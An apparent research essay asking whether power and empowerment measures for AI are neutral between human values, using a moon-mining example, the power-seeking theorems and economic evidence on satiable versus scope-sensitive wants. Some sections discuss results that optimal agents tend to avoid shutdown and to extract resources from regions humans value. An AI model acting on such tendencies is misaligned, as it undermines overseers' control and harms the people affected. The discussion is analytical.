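Suppose an AI looks after a moon for people who have not decided what they want. They will have 100 units of resources if it mines the moon and 1 unit if it leaves the moon alone. The AI has to choose now, and the choice is permanent. The people will later spend everything they have on either hospitals or temples.

```
AI --+-- mines the moon ---+-- 100 units on hospitals
     |                     +-- 100 units on temples
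     |
     +-- leaves it alone --+-- 1 unit on hospitals, moon intact
                           +-- 1 unit on temples, moon intact
```

Each branch has two outcomes, so the branches tie on both the number of states and empowerment, which is 1 bit for each branch. POWER depends on which goals are in the distribution. In the table, 1 is the best possible score on each goal.

| Goals in the distribution | POWER after mining | POWER after leaving it alone |
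|---|---|---|
| As many hospitals as possible, or as many temples as possible | 1 | 0.01 |
| One unit's worth of hospitals, or one unit's worth of temples | 1 | 1 |
| An intact moon | 0 | 1 |

Scope-sensitive goals put mining far ahead, satiable goals make the branches tie, and the non-interventionist goal reverses the order.

A real population would have a mixture of these goals. Let $p$, $q$ and $w$ be the weights of the three rows, adding up to 1. Mining then scores $p + q$ and leaving the moon alone scores $0.01p + q + w$, so mining comes out ahead whenever $0.99p > w$. The weight of the satiable goals, $q$, cancels out, so even if they make up 98 per cent of the distribution, whether mining scores higher depends only on the other 2 per cent. People whose goals are all satiable aren't harmed, since they get what they want either way, but including them does nothing to restrain accumulation.

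The problem of finding a common scale for different values also arises here. If the first unit of hospitals counts equally for the person who wants as many as possible and the person who wants one, the first person's scores become 100 with mining and 1 without. Mining then wins unless keeping the moon intact has more than 99 times the weight of the scope-sensitive goals.

The measures depend on how finely the designer describes the outcomes, even if the designer assumes nothing about goals and gives each outcome an independent random reward. With two outcomes in each branch, both branches have a POWER of 2/3. But people could also divide the 100 units from mining between hospitals and temples. In whole units there are 101 ways to do this, compared with two ways to spend a single unit. If the designer counts each division as a separate outcome, mining leads by 101 states to 2, by 6.7 bits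 of empowerment to 1, and by a POWER of 0.99 to 0.67, although nothing about the moon or the people has changed.

I expect fine-grained descriptions to favour accumulation in general, because larger quantities can be arranged in more ways and because a moon can be altered in many ways but left intact in only one.

The result depends heavily on the choice being permanent. If people could still mine the moon later, leaving it alone would keep all four outcomes possible and score at least as well on every measure discussed so far, as long as the delay had no downside. These measures therefore favour accumulation over preservation only when waiting means losing resources or getting them too late.

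### Why not just count?

Economists had met the problem of counting options well before anyone applied it to AI. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, they proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
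- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they imply that the sets must be ranked by the number of options in them, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive.

The first axiom makes $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ tie. If we add $c$ to both, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ also tie, and repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size tie. The second axiom then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

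Suppose one islander has to leave the island on a blue boat, and another has to stay. Neither has a choice, so they are equally free. Now suppose both are also offered a place on a red boat. The third axiom implies that they are still equally free, but the first islander can choose only the colour of her boat, while the second can choose whether to leave.

The third axiom is the one to give up, because how much freedom an option adds depends on how different it is from the options already there. But then someone has to decide which differences matter. A person who cares only about the colour of boats would say the first islander had gained the more valuable choice. Similarly, counting options gives the difference between 63 and 64 units of hospitals at least as much weight as the difference between a mined moon and an intact one.

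One fix is to value freedom because people may not know what they will want, and to judge options by the preferences they might come to have. This approach is similar to the idea behind POWER, and it requires a list of possible preferences.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to show that most goals favour keeping options open, whichever distribution of goals one starts from. If that were true of human goals, the choice of distribution would matter much less.

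The theorems compare two states, or two actions, where one offers a copy of everything the other offers, meaning that swapping the labels of some states would turn the smaller set of possible futures into part of the larger one. Swapping rewards between states in the same way turns any goal that does better with the smaller set into one that does better with the larger set. Since every goal that favours the smaller set has its own partner that favours the larger, at least half of the ways to rearrange a goal's rewards among states, leaving out ties, must favour the larger set. With some further conditions, the same argument shows that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. It also implies that agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time tend to avoid being shut down, since an agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state.

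"Most" in these theorems therefore means most ways of rearranging rewards among states. The finer description of the moon has 101 outcomes after mining and 2 after leaving it alone. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 to both intact outcomes and 0 to the rest. There are 5,253 ways to place the two rewards of 1 among the 103 outcomes. In 5,050 of them, both are on mined outcomes, so mining is better. In 202, one is on each side, so the two choices tie. Only the original arrangement favours leaving the moon alone.

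The count is correct, but most of the 5,050 goals are ones that nobody has. One, for example, is satisfied only if exactly 12 or exactly 63 units go to hospitals. The count is therefore not evidence that most human values favour mining.

High POWER doesn't even guarantee that an action is best for most of the goals in the distribution. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of the goals and is a detour for the rest.

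In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad raises three objections to using these theorems as evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity. All three also bear on whether the theorems can show that a measure is neutral between human values.

He points out that Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture, at the end, that agents will accumulate resources. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. So showing that accumulation serves most values requires a further argument.

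Thorstad then imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an AI might count sheep for ever. The AI can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. If AI systems would go, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because one state of Dreamland is much like another, then counting states is the wrong way to predict what they would do. The second possibility seems much more plausible, and it applies equally to people, who don't become freer by gaining access to a million ways of counting sheep.

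Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, whatever most rearrangements of those goals would favour. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a valid reward function, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit a crime.

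This objection seems right to me, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Their theorems are more useful when one knows nothing about an agent's goals, but we know a lot about human goals, including that some people want things left alone.

### When values are added up across regions

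*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, also discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The model divides the universe into regions. An AI assigns a value to the condition of each region and moves resources around to make the total value as large as possible.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about "cheap lunches", which are ways of acting in a region that return at least the resources put in and sometimes more. If an AI doesn't care about a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If it can also use the proceeds to gain value elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. The same holds for a region it does care about, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most value it could lose in that region.

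Thorstad replies that the value of each region comes from outside the model, presumably from the designers. They could give the region where humans live a large weight, and the AI would move resources into it. He also suggests making the AI less willing to accept such trade-offs, for example by capping its utility or giving it moral constraints.

The large weight may well answer the worry about AI ignoring humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help when the regions belong to people with different values. Suppose at most $c$ is at stake in one region, the coast with the fishing villages, while the utilitarian's projects elsewhere can grow without limit. Raising the coast's weight raises $c$, but with enough growth the gain elsewhere will still exceed it.

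Limiting the AI's utility may not help either. If the limit applies to the total $U$, for example by using $1 - e^{-U}$ instead, the AI's attitude to risk changes, but it ranks outcomes as before when there is no uncertainty. To protect the coast, the designers would have to limit how much the gains elsewhere can count, or forbid the AI to strip the coast at all. Either way, they would be deciding how much one group may lose to satisfy another group's values.

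### Measures of human power

The most developed recent attempt to build a fair measure is in Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They want an AI that increases people's power without forming beliefs about what those people want. Their measure treats each possible goal as an event that either happens or doesn't, so a person's ability to achieve a goal is a probability and can't exceed 1. They point out that this prevents "utility monsters", imaginary beings that get so much value from resources that a utilitarian would give them everything.

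*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a similar measure from axioms. If $C_g$ is a person's ability to achieve goal $g$, discounted for delay, her power in bits is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so being certain to achieve one goal counts for more than having an even chance at each of two. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$. If a person can achieve any one of $k$ goals for certain, her power is $\log_2 k$. An axiom they call neutrality requires that her power depend only on how many goals she can achieve and how reliably, not on which ones. Another, coverage, requires every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list.

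Suppose the three goals on the list for the moon are at least one unit of hospitals, at least one unit of temples, and an intact moon. Ignoring delay, someone who can decide how to spend the resources can achieve two of these goals after mining and all three if the AI leaves the moon alone. Leaving it alone therefore scores higher, at 1.58 bits compared with 1 bit for mining.

But no single event captures what a scope-sensitive person wants. To represent her, the designer might add goals for "at least two units of hospitals", "at least three", and so on up to 100, and do the same for temples. Mining now makes 200 goals achievable and scores higher, with 7.64 bits to 1.58. Capping each goal at 1 stops any single goal from dominating, but a value can still dominate if it is listed as 200 separate goals.

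Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem in an appendix, where they warn that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this could distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. They consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. That would remove one opportunity for manipulation, but the result would depend on how finely the AI's model of the world divides up states. In the moon example, this again favours mining.

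The measure can also give almost no weight to goals that depend on other people's restraint. It estimates a person's chance of success by averaging over what everyone else might want. Suppose nine neighbours could each mine the moon, and each has an even chance of wanting to. The chance that it stays intact is 1 in 512, which becomes about 0.000004 after squaring. This may accurately reflect how little power a conservationist has, but it means that an AI that mined the moon would lose almost nothing on the measure.

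Heitzig and Potham do restrain accumulation when they combine the power of different people. Their formula is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how strongly the measure protects those with least. Each extra bit matters less to someone who already has many. With $\xi = 1$, if two people have one bit each, taking away one person's only bit lowers the score however much power the other gains. With $\xi = 3$, even unlimited gains for seven other people would not make up for it. This would protect the villager from an AI that wanted to take her last options and give them to the utilitarian. It wouldn't stop the AI from mining the moon if that gave everybody more power on the chosen list of goals.

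Human limitations add one more restraint. People make mistakes when they choose between many options, and past a certain point each new option makes them less able to get what they want. In one simple model, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose well. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about 19. An AI that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as it could.

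### Which goals count?

No measure can be used to choose between mining the moon and leaving it alone without an assumption about which goals count. POWER requires a distribution over goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a list of goals, and an unweighted sum over that list gives each one equal weight. Empowerment and state counting aren't defined in terms of goals, but they require a description of the world, and choosing how detailed to make it has much the same effect as choosing which goals count.

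Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to the goals they are likely to have. The weights would then come from the people affected, which seems much better than having them depend on how a programmer happened to describe the world. But an AI that weights goals by what people want today no longer treats the question of values as open, and it still needs a common scale for comparing strong wishes with modest ones.

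Some comparisons don't require deciding how much each option matters. If one action keeps every option that another keeps and adds some more, it preserves more options however we weigh hospitals against temples. This is a reason to leave the moon alone while people can still mine it later at no extra cost. The method gives no answer once waiting would put some of the resources out of reach, because each action then keeps something that the other loses. Even the easy case assumes that an extra option is never bad. Someone who wants the moon left alone for good may disagree, because other people might mine it while they still can.

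## Would the balance of values shift while the decision waits?

A designer who weights goals by what people want also has to decide when to ask them. If an AI protects everyone for a century before asking, it may find a very different mixture of values from today's. People may use their resources differently once they are much richer, and some may own a much larger share of the total. Both changes could favour scope-sensitive values even if the AI treated everyone alike and nobody changed their mind.

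### What people want now

Many economics textbooks teach that human wants are unlimited. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, the social psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this by asking 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would want in it. The participants chose between eight lotteries with equal odds. The prizes rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Someone who always wanted more had no reason to choose a smaller prize.

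In 86 per cent of the countries, a majority wanted $10 million or less. The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8 to 39 per cent across countries, and Bain puts it below 25 per cent overall in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* These people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. The researchers found no link between wanting as much as possible and a country's level of economic development. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, about half the participants in Argentina, India and Russia would have settled for roughly $1 million, while most Americans wanted at least $100 million.

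These answers are about people's own lives. Someone who pictured a house by the sea and chose $10 million may still think that every further cataract operation is worth paying for, and may not have thought of using lottery winnings for that. The participants were also thinking of what money could buy in 2022. If $100 million could buy an extra century of healthy life, many of them would probably want that much.

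Some economists replied that Richard Easterlin had already shown wants to be insatiable. Easterlin used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten desirable things, such as a second car and a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more things than they had. Bain objects that these analyses relied on selected parts of the data and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income. When Bain and Bongiorno analysed the full dataset of 11,865 people in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*, those with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and a substantial proportion had none. The list couldn't capture wants beyond its ten items, but the surveys also included general questions about wealth, and only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.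 That proportion rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so people's appetite for wealth can change noticeably within a generation.

For moral values, the best-known evidence comes from contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a public benefit and ask people what they would pay for it. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues questioned 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta about migrating waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. New regulations would require covers for the ponds. Some people read that the covers would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The questionnaires were otherwise identical.

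| Deaths prevented each year | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

Multiplying the number of birds by a hundred raised the average offer by a tenth, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 1,607 people, one group offered more on average to reduce the harm from small oil spills than another group offered to reduce the harm from small and large spills together.

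Exxon paid for this research after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989. It faced damage claims that might rest on surveys of this kind, so it stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. The researchers say Exxon didn't influence how they carried out the work, and Desvousges recalls expecting the method to pass such a simple test.

The respondents' answers probably don't show that people's concern for birds is satiable. If they did, the saturation point would be 2,000 birds or fewer, and the respondents would not mind whether the other 198,000 died. That is very hard to believe, because if someone had offered them a free choice between saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000, nearly all of them would surely have chosen the larger number.

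The flat answers have better explanations. Each respondent saw only one number, and few people know whether 20,000 dead ducks is a lot. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later pointed out that shoppers have an easier task because they can compare the products in front of them. He cites a study in which people responded more to quantity when they could see several levels of a benefit. Money is also an awkward measure of how much people care. Someone who offers $80 for 2,000 birds and values every bird equally should offer $8,000 for 200,000, which is more than many households can spare. Many respondents may just have named a sum that felt like a decent donation.

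The way researchers ask the question also strongly affects the answers. When the team asked people whether they would pay $1,000 towards the oil-spill measures, 34 per cent agreed, but when people named their own figure, only 3 per cent offered that much or more. Answers this unstable can't be used to locate a saturation point. Desvousges and colleagues did not determine why the offers were so flat.

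The evidence therefore suggests that most people's private wants are fairly modest, at least given today's goods and prices. It doesn't show how their moral values depend on scale, which many people may not have worked out for themselves.

### When one person grows richer

Someone who wants only $10 million for her own life may also have a weak desire that more resources would keep helping to fulfil. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, explains why that desire could eventually determine how she uses almost everything she owns. They expect decision-makers after advanced AI arrives to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today.

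Suppose she spends $c$ on herself and $g$ on a cause, and her satisfaction is

$$U = a\ln c + b\,g.$$

Because of the logarithm, each extra unit she spends on herself matters less than the one before, while every unit she spends on the cause matters equally. She does best to spend on herself until another unit would do equally well in either use, which happens when $a/c = b$, or $c = a/b$. If $a/b$ is 1,000, she cares so little about the cause that she gives it nothing until she has more than 1,000 units. With a million units, she still spends only 1,000 on herself and gives the cause 99.9 per cent, even though her values haven't changed.

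The cause need not be a charitable one. Forethought points out that selfish wants can also rise in proportion to resources. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want ever more copies of herself living in bliss, or want to collect galaxies. If she has two such wants, a tiny difference between them can decide how she spends all her resources. For example, if each unit she spends on shrines to herself satisfies her 1 per cent more than a unit she spends on making strangers happy, she'll spend everything on shrines, even if she sincerely cares about the strangers.

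She may also want positional goods, which people value for having more of them than somebody else. Forethought's example is a person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. If both rivals double their efforts, neither gets ahead, so such a want could use up any amount of resources without leaving anybody better satisfied. In the lottery survey, people who wanted $100 billion were more likely than others to value power and success, which is some reason to take the desire for positional goods seriously.

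Forethought uses billionaires' giving as a rough check on whether wealth makes people more generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. They give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of that return. If private wants were quickly satisfied and altruistic ones were not, one might expect people this rich to give far more.

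Forethought treats this only as weak evidence, and it may be weaker still. Billionaires can't be spending most of the remaining $750 billion on luxuries. They reinvest much of it, as would someone who planned to give everything away in fifty years. The figure shows that great wealth doesn't make people give quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will eventually want to do with the money.

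History also fits poorly with the idea that people choose more like total utilitarians as they grow richer. Over the past two centuries, families in rich countries have become much smaller, as parents who could afford many children chose to have few. Forethought estimates that if American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of whom a total utilitarian would expect to be glad to be alive.

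Some people, like the villager, have no want that keeps growing, and any wealth they don't need will lie idle unless they save it, trade it or give it away. So the shift within people doesn't require everyone to have a hidden scope-sensitive side. If only some people have one, they will be the ones with a use for the extra resources. This is one reason a bargain over the future could turn out differently depending on whether people make it before or after they grow rich.

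Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose wants rise in proportion to resources as among people in general. Even so, if 1 person in 100 in the general population is an altruist of the relevant kind, about nine-tenths of the people with such wants will have other aims.

### When savers outgrow spenders

The balance could also shift between people. In 2013, Christiano argued that natural selection favours patience, if selection includes markets and politics. Patient investors earn higher returns and accumulate more. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Citizens who care what the government will look like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win today's disputes. Christiano concluded that if selection works efficiently, the most influential people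 in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what would happen then.

He thought history doesn't look like this because people pass on their values very imperfectly. Children grow up to disagree with their parents, and a foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's. Machine intelligence could remove this obstacle if people could directly choose the values of the systems that succeed them.

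Economists have a precise version of the argument about investors. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some people are more patient than others, the most patient will end up with all the capital. Robert Becker proved a result of this kind in 1980, for a model in which people can't borrow against their future wages. In the long run of that model, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. The others would be much worse off if AI made human labour worthless.

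In a simple case, someone has wealth $W$ and no wages, and each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction. She values next year's satisfaction at a fraction $\beta$ of this year's. Her best plan is to save the fraction $\beta$ of her wealth every year, so with a return of $r$ her wealth becomes $\beta(1+r)W$ a year later. If one person has a $\beta$ of 0.99 and another has 0.97, the ratio of the first person's wealth to the second's grows by about 2 per cent every year indefinitely.

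How long this takes to matter depends on the numbers. Imagine that savers own 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvest the whole of a 5 per cent return. Everyone else spends two-fifths of their returns, so their wealth grows at 3 per cent. The two groups will own equal amounts after

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.05/1.03)} \approx 239 \text{ years}.$$

Now suppose AI makes the economy grow so fast that returns reach 50 per cent. If people keep the same habits, the savers' wealth grows at 50 per cent a year and everyone else's at 30 per cent, and the two groups have equal wealth after about 32 years.

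| Length of the wait | Savers' share at 5% against 3% | Savers' share at 50% against 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 10 years | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| 100 years | 6.5% | over 99.99% |

Deferring the decision for a century would therefore do the spenders little harm in one economy but remove nearly all their influence in the other.

The second column assumes that people keep spending two-fifths of their returns when returns are ten times as high. If they instead follow the rule in the simple case, with $\beta$ equal to 0.99 and 0.97, the savers take about 225 years to catch up whatever the return is. The less patient people then spend 3 per cent of their wealth every year, so when returns rise they save most of the increase. Faster growth speeds up the shift only if people's spending rises with their returns.

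Patience is also different from scope-sensitivity. A monastery that wants to keep one chapel open for ten thousand years is patient without being scope-sensitive, while someone who wants as many dinners as possible by Friday is scope-sensitive without being patient. Christiano's argument favours patient values, so it favours scope-sensitive ones only if people who hold them are more likely to save. Forethought gives a reason to think they are: people who care impartially about everyone can help more people later by saving now. People with satiable values also have less reason to continue saving once they have enough. The connection is plausible, but weaker than the argument about patience itself.

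Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examines Christiano's argument with a model that biologists use for competing populations. If $x$ is the share of people who care most about the long term, and $f_L$ and $f_S$ are the rates at which they and everyone else spread, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_L - f_S).$$

As long as the first group spreads faster, its share keeps rising, and Crawford proves that it approaches 100 per cent. The proof assumes that the groups' current shares alone determine how much faster the first group spreads. If its advantage fades for another reason, such as spenders gradually learning to save, its share can level off below 100 per cent. Suppose the first group starts at 1 per cent with an advantage of 2 percentage points a year, and the advantage halves every fifty years. Its share will never get much beyond 4 per cent.

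Crawford then adds fanatics to the model, who also care intensely about the long term but want something terrible. In one run, people with values like Christiano's begin at 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics begin at 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. Christiano's group rises to just over 20 per cent and then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. Nobody knows the real rates, and Crawford thinks it implausible that any one group would keep the highest rate for ever. Still, the example shows that selection for patience could favour fanatics just as well as utilitarians.

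Crawford also doubts that people with long-term concerns will gain more influence at all. They have more reason to worry about unforeseen consequences and about having the wrong values, so they may hesitate while others act. A politician who thinks only of the next election can still leave a climate treaty or redesign an institution, with effects that last for generations. This is a difficulty for deferral, because the people who take its advice most seriously are the most likely to hold back, and people who have already made up their minds don't have that reason to wait.

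### Can everyone copy the savers?

Christiano's later strategy-stealing assumption suggests a way to preserve the balance. The name comes from an argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt a player. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game. If she did, the first player could make any opening move and then follow her strategy as if he were the second player, so both would win, which is impossible.

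Christiano applied the idea to humans competing with AI systems, but it can also apply to people with different values. If the utilitarian's AI reinvests everything, the villager's AI can do the same. The two AIs will behave differently only when they use what they have gathered. On this assumption, the villager's share needn't fall just because she wants less.

A person's share of influence could fall if her AI let her spend freely while the decision waits. Christiano expected any such loss to happen only once, and didn't think it changed the basic picture. Wei Dai found that too glib. If people would wish, after reflection, that they had given the long term more weight, they could lose much of what the universe might have offered through even a single loss of influence. Dai also argued more generally that an AI that follows its user's current wishes will follow her mistaken ones too, so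 it may lose ground to an AI that doesn't have to.

Christiano answered that the AI should follow the preferences a person would have on reflection. He also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

The disagreement matters for deferral because an AI that saved equally on everybody's behalf would prevent patient people from gaining ground during the wait. But it would also have to overrule people who have other plans for their own money. If the villager wanted to repair the harbour this year, for example, her AI would have to refuse on the grounds that she'd be glad later. Letting people spend as they like would avoid this, but it would allow the balance to shift.

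Some values may also be at a disadvantage even if everyone has an equally capable and patient AI. In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined agents like locusts, which want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. When they reach a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. Someone who wanted to use that galaxy for anything else couldn't copy them without destroying most of what she wanted to use.

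Carlsmith contrasts the locusts with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Like the utilitarian, this AI would prefer not to waste galaxies in a race, so the two could agree to slow down. The locusts would refuse because they like the burning. Carlsmith concedes that he picked the example to cause trouble, and he later regretted the insulting name. But he expects competition to push in the same direction more gradually, by rewarding anyone who starts to value power or growth for its own sake.

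The locusts change which values gain from a long competition. Suppose the utilitarian and the locusts begin with equal resources and earn equal returns, but every century she uses 1 per cent of her resources to support happy lives. After 1,000 centuries her holdings are about a 23,000th of theirs. She could keep pace by always postponing that use, but then the happy lives would never exist, and she would behave just like someone who wants resources for their own sake. Scope-sensitive values may do better than satiable ones in a contest of growth, but they are also at a disadvantage against values that never require anyone to stop growing.

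Other handicaps on Carlsmith's list affect the villager more than the utilitarian. An agent that has to protect fragile human beings or one particular coast has a weakness that its rivals can exploit, whereas the utilitarian can move her projects to another star. Refusing to lie or steal may also put people at a disadvantage, as may taking time to reflect. Carlsmith concludes that good futures would probably require some limits on this kind of competition, although he finds the power needed to enforce them frightening.

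Nobody yet knows how much harm locusts could do. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it easily, locusts could seize only what nobody else had claimed. They would be far more dangerous if attackers have the advantage, or if the race for unclaimed galaxies is close.

### What could stop or reverse the shift

These calculations all hold people's values fixed, although deferral is meant to let them change. Reflection might make people more sensitive to scale. A respondent who offered $25 to save 2,000 birds might be embarrassed to learn that she would have offered the same for 200,000. Forethought thinks that reflection aided by superintelligent AI could plausibly make people much more likely to adopt values that treat twice the resources as twice as good and give the distant future full weight.

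But reflection can work in the other direction. A man who has chased money all his life may realise that he only wanted his father's approval, and a utilitarian may decide that her theory was a mistake. Forethought compares people's values to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are bound to be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People agree about health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any goal. They may agree much less once everyone is healthy and rich and has to decide what to do with that health and wealth.

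Many people may not want to reflect in this way. Forethought gives the example of someone who buys his partner a birthday present even though he may suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, he would see no reason to favour his partner over a stranger. Others may ask an AI to help them think, but only within the limits of their religion or environmentalism. Satiable and local values could survive a very long period of reflection if the people who hold them don't want to put them at risk.

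Values also change under pressure from people with more power. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A group whose share of the world's wealth kept growing could exert similar pressure on everyone else, so shifts in wealth and shifts in values could reinforce each other.

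Forethought notes that patient values won't have time to become dominant if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions last. In the slow economy, the savers' share has barely moved after ten years. But settling after ten years also gives people only ten years to learn what they want, which defeats much of the purpose of waiting. This conflict would be less severe if AI let people think much faster, because they could learn more before the balance shifts. A society that could do a thousand years' worth of moral philosophy in a decade might lose very little by settling early.

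People with satiable values can also save, and may do so almost without trying, because modest wants make saving easier. Suppose the villager's group owns 99 units and needs 1 unit a year for the villages, with returns at 5 per cent. It earns 4.95 units in the first year, spends 1 and has 3.95 left to reinvest. If it keeps reinvesting whatever it doesn't need, its spending soon becomes tiny relative to its wealth. A rival group that starts with 1 unit and saves everything will increase its share of their combined wealth from 1 per cent to no more than about 1.25 per cent.

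The villager's group does need a reason to reinvest, such as wanting a reserve against disasters or something to offer in a later bargain. It also has to be rich enough to live on its returns, which here takes 20 units. A group with the same needs but only 15 units would have to sell a little more every year and would have nothing left in under thirty years. Waiting is therefore especially dangerous for people who start out poor, whatever their values.

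People who have enough may own more even as their share falls. In the slow economy, the spenders' share falls from 99 per cent to 50 per cent over 239 years, but by then they own more than a thousand times what they started with.

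## Do satiable values lose anything if they get all they need?

The best reply to the charge that deferral favours resource-hungry values is that people with modest wants don't obviously lose anything if their share of the world's wealth halves while they come to own a thousand times more. The villager in the hundred-unit example needs only 1 unit. As long as she gets it, it makes no difference to her whether the utilitarian has 1 unit or 99, so accumulation helps the utilitarian and harms nobody.

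The reply depends on two assumptions: that the villager cares only about the resources in her own hands, and that she can keep them.

### A small guaranteed share

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) turn this idea into a policy principle they call "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. Under this principle, if advanced AI makes the world enormously rich, a wide range of satiable values should each get the tiny fraction of resources needed to fulfil them.

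Bostrom and colleagues' main example is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone, plus futuristic healthcare and entertainment, all paid for with 5 per cent of world output. For 7.6 billion people, the income alone comes to about $300 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times the output of 2017, depending on how one adjusts for price differences between countries, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. But Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that the economy might double every year, or even every month, once machines match human intelligence.

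At this level of wealth, it matters most that generosity isn't zero. A poor state that gives 0.1 per cent of its output in foreign aid makes little difference to the world, but an extremely rich state that gives the same share might provide everybody on Earth with an excellent life. Raising the share to 10 per cent might then add very little. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people should try above all to reduce the chance of there being no altruism.

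The villager has a similar reason to prefer a guarantee, because 1 unit for certain is worth twice as much to her as an even chance of all 100. Bostrom and colleagues think most people feel this way about power too, and would much rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives.

Powerful people who are unsure which values are right have a reason to be magnanimous, because it lets them hedge while giving up very little. Many people alive today would also prefer a magnanimous future, because some of their interests are sacrificed only when resources are scarce. Bostrom and colleagues add that decent people will want to be at least a little generous.

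The arithmetic assumes that the cost of satisfying a value stays roughly fixed while the economy grows. If the number of people who need an income grows as fast as output, 5 per cent will never be enough.

Bostrom and colleagues also restrict the principle to values that have some support and that others oppose only, or almost only, because of the resources they use. The fishing villages might not qualify, because if most people came to believe that killing fish was wrong, they would object to the villages however few resources it took to maintain them. Forethought gives a similar present-day example: most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which a minority of people value highly and which arguably do society little harm. People can need very few resources and still not get what they want, because others won't allow it.

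### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought applies the idea of a small share to all the galaxies within reach. Suppose most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the utilitarians settled the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies. The utilitarians would give up only a 20-billionth of the resources they could have used, and the majority would still get almost everything it wanted. In a shorter version of the idea, Will MacAskill imagines environmentalists keeping the Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

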